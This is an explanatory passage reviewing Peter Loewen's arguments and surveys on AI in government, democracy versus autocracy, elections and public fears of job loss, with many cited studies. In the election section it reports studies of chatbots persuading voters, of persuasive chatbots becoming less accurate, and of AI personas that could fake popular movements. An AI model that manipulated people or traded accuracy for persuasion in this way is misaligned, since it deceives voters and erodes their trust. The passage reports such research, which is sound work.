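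The second example was Statistics Canada's plan, which became public in 2018, to collect the bank transactions of about half a million Canadians without asking them. Loewen said nobody made a forceful case for it. The agency did have a case, because fewer people were answering its spending surveys and official inflation figures depend on knowing what households buy. But the chief statistician made that argument mostly after the press had broken the story. Loewen also mentioned people's fear that the tax authority would see their accounts, which the Statistics Act already forbids. The privacy commissioner objected for a different reason, concluding in 2019 that the project as designed was neither necessary nor proportionate. Arguing for the plan more forcefully would not have resolved that objection, but requesting less detailed data might have.

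Loewen also cited a new paper, which he admitted he had only skimmed, on how the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, harmed app makers. His description fits work by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, who estimated in 2022 that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new apps entering it. They did not estimate the value of the privacy that users gained. The example also has little to do with government, since the GDPR lets public bodies process personal data without consent for tasks set out in law. Estonia, the digital state that Loewen joked everyone brings up, is itself subject to the GDPR.

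Loewen's claim that people's behaviour shows they will trade their data is the weakest part of his argument. Joseph Turow and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2015 and found that most were resigned, meaning they wanted control over their data but believed they had already lost it. People also cannot leave the tax authority, which can fine them, the way they can delete an app. Resignation is also very different from the citizen consent that Loewen asks for elsewhere. His demand that leaders argue their case in the open fits his own theory much better.

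Hadfield shared his frustration. Before the pandemic shutdown, her institute had worked with Diabetes Action Canada, whose researchers could wait three years for hospitals to agree to share clinical data. But she put more hope than he did in new technical and legal arrangements, which she believed could open such records to research and still protect patients, so that the public would have to give up less in exchange. Loewen pictured Ontario running so many medical trials that they might pay for much of its health system. In support, he claimed that the province is the largest single purchaser of health care in North America, but Medicare, the American programme for older people, spends more than ten times as much.

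### What he wants from regulation

In the lectures, Loewen asked for rules that enable the use of AI as well as restrain it. He said the technology was moving faster than anyone could write legislation, and that national rules would work only if countries cooperated to make them coherent and testable. He also said companies were waiting for a common framework before they invested, but they have spent enormous sums on AI since 2022 without one. His more durable point is that a government that uses AI will be better at regulating it elsewhere, because its officials will know how the systems behave.

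He left open who should do the regulating. Hadfield proposed an "ecosystem" of organisations that would work out what fairness or security requires of a system and certify that it complies. She was encouraged by British thinking along these lines and found the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, too "top down" to keep up with the technology. The act has since become law, and *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which somewhat supports her complaint. But certifiers may depend on the companies they judge, a risk similar to that of the veterans' board, which graded its own work and gave itself more than 90%.

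### Do democracies have the advantage?

Loewen wanted AI in government to be as transparent as possible so that people could criticise and correct it. He thought this capacity for correction would give democracies an advantage over autocracies, an idea he credited to the political scientist Henry Farrell. Loewen argued that AI would amplify an autocracy's weaknesses, whereas many people fear that China will combine mass surveillance with machine learning and become a "technocratic leviathan". An autocracy's rulers hear little honest criticism, so biased systems lead to more repression, which leaves even less criticism to learn from. In a democracy, people harmed by a system can organise, sue and vote.

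Farrell (2019) had been more tentative, calling the idea "no more than a plausible conjecture" in *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*. He described a feedback loop in which police watch one group more closely and so arrest more of its members, the arrests make the group look dangerous in the data, and a model trained on that data leads to more policing of the group. He expected an autocracy caught in such loops to become more monstrous and less stable. Farrell, Newman and Wallace later made a similar case in *Spirals of Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. Farrell (2023) described that essay's bold statements as "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*.

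The best support comes from a study by the political scientist Eddie Yang, which Farrell summarised. Yang took ten million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and scored them with a Chinese company's model for detecting sensitive content. People who have lived with censorship avoid saying what they think, so a model trained on their posts is bad at recognising what they might say in a crisis. Adding more such posts hardly helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy considerably. An autocracy can therefore use data from freer countries to fill some of the gaps in what it knows. Yang (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, even concluded that autocracies have the advantage in AI, because they get good data from democracies while democracies get data distorted by repression.

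The democratic advantage looks weakest in surveillance. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched Chinese government contracts with 9,267 incidents of unrest (a count given in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*). Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. To test whether it worked, the researchers looked at weather conditions that make protest more likely. These conditions led to less unrest in places where the police had already built up more of the technology, while AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference. Companies that won politically motivated contracts were producing about 49% more software two years later and were three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues find that AI strengthens the regime, but they do not attribute China's stability mainly to it.

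Both findings can be true, because a government can misread what its people want and still recognise protesters' faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI is good at identifying known individuals but doubt that it can pick out unknown dissidents from a whole population. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

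Loewen's contrast between democracies and autocracies also leaves out the countries in between. Chu, Chang and Lin (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, found that AI and related technology held back democracy in many countries over ten years, and argued that rulers gain more than civil society because they hold the administrative data. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, note that reported dissent in China has kept rising. They worry more about governments that are becoming authoritarian and can now buy ready-made surveillance systems.

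Democracies do not correct themselves quickly either. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged annual income to accuse hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money, ran for about three years before the government conceded in court in 2019 that the method was unlawful. A court did stop it, as one would expect from Loewen's argument. His modest claim that democracies have better ways of finding their mistakes is sound, but the claim that AI will weaken autocracies lacks sufficient evidence.

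### AI in election campaigns

Loewen and Harper Reed, formerly the chief technology officer of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, discussed AI's effect on elections as guests on the 2024 episode of the University of Toronto's podcast. Reed said the campaign had used technology less to change people's opinions than to make sure they voted. He said he worried less about AI itself than about who had access to it and how they used it. Loewen was more worried about the loss of human contact, and about voters' suspicion when they cannot tell who is behind a machine.

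Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke tested something close to this in studies of more than 7,600 Americans, published in *Political Communication* in 2025. People disliked AI in campaigns and objected most to deceptive uses, as Loewen would expect. But parties that used AI to deceive did not become significantly less popular, even among their opponents. Instead, support for restricting AI rose. Voters seem to blame the technology more than the politicians who misuse it, which gives campaigns little reason to avoid deceptive uses.

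Unease does not protect people from persuasion either. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk with chatbots that argued for a candidate. In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points. The participants had volunteered for these conversations, whereas a real campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk. In another 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues told some readers that a policy message came from an AI, which did not make it less persuasive.

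Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and reported in *Science* in 2025 that the techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. During Canada's election that year, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill and Toronto, found Facebook advertisements that imitated news reports and used fake footage of politicians to promote investment scams. These advertisements relied on the same confusion about who is speaking.

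In *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned that coordinated groups of AI personas could soon imitate a popular movement. If this forecast came true, politicians would have trouble telling what the public thinks, and democracies would face a version of the information problem that Farrell expects in autocracies.

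## His surveys on job fears, regulation and political backlash

In May and June 2019, Loewen and Benjamin Allen Stevens surveyed 1,995 Canadians for *Automation, AI and Anxiety* to measure fear of job loss. They used several survey panels and set quotas for age, gender and region. Two years later, Loewen told civil servants that this fear made citizens warier of government algorithms.

### Fear and exposure in 2019

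About a tenth of respondents expected to lose their job to a machine within five years, and a quarter within ten. According to the University of Toronto, more than half were certain it would not happen within five years, and about a quarter were certain it would not happen within 25. Loewen and Stevens compared these expectations with people's actual exposure, measured by task, and found that 93% of respondents had at least one task that machines did better than most people.

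They concluded that Canadians underestimate their exposure and so will not retrain in time. But the gap between the two sets of figures does not necessarily mean that Canadians are mistaken. If a computer could draw up a nurse's shift rota better, she has an exposed task but still has every reason to expect to keep her job. Public Policy Forum's *Do Canadians’ fears about automation push them to populism?* (2019), a preview of the report, claimed the opposite, that fear of job loss was greater than exposure to it. Both claims could be true if the wrong people are worrying, and the preview notes that the most anxious were not necessarily the most exposed.

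People who expected more job losses were more likely to hold populist and nativist views, which included distrusting elites and political parties, wanting a strong leader and favouring limits on immigration. Fear of job losses explained more of the variation in populist attitudes than income, employment or any demographic trait did. But worried respondents had much the same voting intentions as others in that year's federal election, and no party had an advantage among them. When asked what government should do, people preferred paying companies to retrain workers, spending more on science and technical education, and retraining older workers. Cutting immigration was less popular, though the most fearful were more open to it.

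In 2019 a political backlash was only a possibility, as reflected in the report's subtitle, *Policy Preferred, Populism Possible*. In a follow-up during the pandemic, Loewen and Blake Lee-Whiting saw no large populist backlash in Canada, but thought one might come, perhaps against immigration, if the government failed to create jobs. Canadians did turn against high immigration in 2023 and 2024, but they mostly complained about housing and the cost of living rather than automation.

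### Tasks, jobs and the evidence of 2026

In his 2022 lecture to civil servants, Loewen drew a more comforting conclusion from similar data. He said that machines could do some of the tasks in nearly every job but all of the tasks in almost none, so they would change most jobs and eliminate few.

Even if AI automates only some of the tasks in each job, people can still lose their jobs. Suppose ten benefits officers each spend 40% of their time summarising files, and software takes over the summaries. Six officers can now handle the same number of claims. Whether the other four keep their jobs depends on whether the department uses the freed time to clear its backlog or cuts its payroll, so counting automatable tasks isn't enough to predict job losses.

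The count also goes out of date. In 2019 a machine typically did one step and handed the result back to a person. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They plan the work, write the code, test it and fix what fails. A job is more than a list of tasks largely because someone has to join the tasks together, and agents now do some of that too.

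Employment figures so far support Loewen more than the technology might suggest, though less so for young workers. In a Stanford study of August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, coding-intensive professions grew about as fast as other jobs, but the gains went mainly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated (Government of Canada, 2026). Between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, vacancies fell at a similar rate in more and less exposed occupations, which suggests that something other than AI caused much of the decline. Some of these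 trends also began before the new tools were widely available.

If AI is responsible for part of young people's employment losses, it is mostly because employers are hiring less, while dismissing few existing staff. That fits Loewen's claim about whole jobs, but it still leaves some graduates without work. His 2019 question would have missed these graduates because they had no job to fear losing.

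### Twenty-one countries in 2023

GPO-AI, his international survey, gathered 23,882 responses in 12 languages, from samples matched to each country's census. Half of respondents supported the development of AI. People in China, India, Indonesia and Kenya were especially positive, and those in France, the United States, Canada and Britain were the most negative. In data that the project supplied to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), about half of respondents were concerned about jobs. Roughly as many were concerned about malicious use, and about half as many about bias.

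Although 73% of respondents felt they understood what AI is, the Schwartz Reisman Institute reported that only 30% had heard of deepfakes, the realistic fake images, audio and video that AI can produce. When asked to choose who should regulate AI, respondents favoured technology companies over the alternatives, but only 21% said they trusted those companies to regulate themselves. Many probably took the first question to be about who understands the technology and the second to be about who would put the public first.

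The samples also call for some caution. Across the 21 countries, 40% of respondents said they used ChatGPT, and 53% of those users did so at least weekly, so about a fifth of respondents were weekly users. These countries hold more than half of the world's population, and a fifth of their adults would be several hundred million people, but OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users worldwide that November. Either respondents exaggerated or the samples leaned towards people keen on technology. That skew would be worst in countries where fewer people are online, which include some of the most enthusiastic countries.

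Citing the survey in a talk at Cornell, Loewen said that people in rich democracies were the least optimistic that AI would make their jobs easier. The Cornell Chronicle's headline ranked the United States last. Other pollsters have also found Americans unusually wary. In a mid-2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries, 37% of Americans thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 78% of Indonesians.

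The contrast between rich and poor countries is less secure. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries surveyed in early 2025. Across them, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact* noted that Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans, Italians and Greeks, while people in wealthy South Korea were more optimistic.

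Canadians have become more worried since Loewen's surveys. The clearest evidence comes from the Environics Institute (2025), which gave Canadian workers the same statement twice, two years apart, and found that the share worried about losing their job to computers or robots rose from 27% to 42%. These figures are not comparable with the tenth who expected to lose their job in 2019, since people can worry about losing a job without expecting to. Another survey, in September 2025, asked 2,519 working Canadians about a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Canadian workers split on threat of AI job loss*, 16% thought this very likely, 48% somewhat likely and 36% unlikely.

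Loewen's own data only partly support the emphasis he put at Cornell on fairness in government AI. Relatively few people in the 21 countries worried about bias, and respondents to his earlier surveys accepted efficiency as a reason for using algorithms about as readily as fairness. People may still care a great deal about fairness when the decision is about them.

### AI compared with offshoring

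Loewen's most informative work on jobs is a set of experiments with Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein, Michael Alvarez and Bart Bonikowski. They asked whether AI would provoke the kind of anger that followed offshoring, the movement of work to cheaper countries. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians for them in November 2023.

The team wrote 81 scenarios that combined changes in prices with changes in employment. In one, smartphone prices halved, a quarter of factory jobs disappeared and data science jobs grew by a quarter. In another, prices stayed the same and customer service lost a quarter of its jobs. Each person judged four scenarios picked at random. Half the design concerned AI and half offshoring, and nobody saw both, so the researchers could compare how people reacted to the same gains and losses when the cause differed.

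In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (2025), Magistro, Borwein and colleagues reported that people preferred AI to offshoring overall. The preference was clearest among American Democrats, while Republicans and Canadians were more divided. Respondents were also at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. This suggests that voters will not judge AI only by who gets laid off, but the result depends on the amounts in the scenarios. Halving the price of a phone is a large change, and a 10% discount might have mattered much less beside the same job losses. Respondents may also have given more weight to price because they could all imagine buying the phone, while most of them did not work in the factory.

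The same survey asked how people believed AI would affect wages, hiring, prices and skills. The team used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their patterns of answers, and found four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to make workers more capable, and "substituters" expect it to replace them. The other two are sceptics, who doubt that AI will have the promised effects, and people who are unsure. In a 2024 article, *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues said that substituters slightly outnumbered complementers.

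Magistro (2026) explained in *Mapping the Mindsets* that substituters leaned Republican and were more likely to want immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation. Complementers leaned Democratic and preferred retraining and education. The team's paper on these groups, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, concluded that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. A person's party may shape what they believe about AI, in which case their views could change quickly once party leaders take a side.

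Loewen referred to a growing partisan divide in his Cornell talk, but a survey taken once cannot show that a divide is growing. Later evidence shows less partisan division over regulation. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, polled American voters three times in 2025 and found that large majorities in both parties opposed stopping states from making their own AI laws. In 2026 Magistro, Borwein and Alvarez won funding to track Americans' beliefs for two years, which should show whether the parties are moving apart.

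### The backlash thesis

Loewen and the same four colleagues drew on these results in *The Coming AI Backlash*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2025. They warned that AI layoffs would become a major political issue and that governments might respond with the wrong policies.

On a scale from one to five, respondents gave retraining an average of about four. Regulation of AI came second and social spending third. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2. According to the essay, people ranked retraining first whatever their party, but it also says that Republicans rated immigration restrictions 4.0, higher than retraining. The Republican rating matters more to the thesis, because it means that Republicans already prefer the policy the essay warns against.

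The essay gives several reasons why bad policy might win. Before a technology spreads, the people who stand to gain from it have a reason to promise compensation to those who will lose, but they can break that promise once the technology is in place. Retraining needs laws, money and years of work, whereas a government can often deport people under existing law and publish the number of deportations the next month. Foreigners are also easier to blame than software. According to the essay, restrictions on immigration and trade would backfire, because scarcer labour and more expensive imports give firms more reason to automate.

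This is a plausible account of how politicians behave, but the survey does not show that AI would make voters more hostile to immigrants. Many Republicans already wanted less immigration, so an average of 4.0 combines that view with any effect of the scenario. Better evidence comes from an experiment by the political scientist Nicole Wu, which the essay cites. When she told Americans that robots threatened jobs, Republicans became more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turned against trade.

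Hostility to immigration can also lead a party to favor automation. The Parti Québécois, which wants independence for Quebec, proposed using automation and robots in place of immigrant workers, an example Loewen and his colleagues discussed in their 2024 article. Such a proposal would be an unusual form of AI backlash, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2019 idea that nativism grows out of fear of machines.

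The essay proposes acting early, with retraining, income support and regulation, partly paid for by taxes on large AI companies. It cites research by Yotam Margalit, who found that under George W. Bush the governing party did better in counties where more laid-off workers qualified for retraining. But voters may reward the offer of help whether or not the courses work, and evaluations of America's main scheme for workers displaced by trade differ on whether it raised their earnings. It is also unclear what people mean when they endorse retraining. Magistro herself asked, in Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, whether it means teaching people to use AI or moving them into work that AI affects less.

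### What a regulator can learn

Regulators can learn little about which rules to write from general support for regulation, because support can vary widely from rule to rule. Among local American policymakers, for example, 80% backed stricter data privacy rules and 73% backed rules on how organisations deploy AI, but only 34% would ban facial recognition by police, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

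*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, based on surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, reported that the two groups reason differently about how AI affects firms, consumers and workers. A minister who consults mayors may therefore get a poor idea of what residents think.

Surveys are also bad at showing how much people care. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) presented an argument in May that a backlash had not yet arrived, because AI ranked only 29th among the issues Americans considered important. It added that Americans had disliked social media for ten years without much political action. A month later, GZERO Media (2026) reported a survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. The questions covered different countries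 and time frames, and someone who expects AI to be a serious problem by 2031 can still vote on grocery prices this year.

People do vote on AI when a ballot gives them a concrete choice. In November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Opponents talked mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution. Loewen and his colleagues had expected layoffs to provoke anger at immigrants and trade, but here people living near data centres were angry at the industry itself. These opponents also look much like the issue public that Loewen warned civil servants about in 2021.

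Regulators could learn more from his experiments if respondents had to choose between policies. The 2019 respondents were willing to support a large bundle of measures, and the 2023 respondents could give all five policies top marks, because nothing they approved took money from anything else. A survey could offer a retraining scheme with a stated tax increase, or a rule that gives people a human review of an automated benefit decision but adds three weeks to the wait. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would show what people are prepared to give up.
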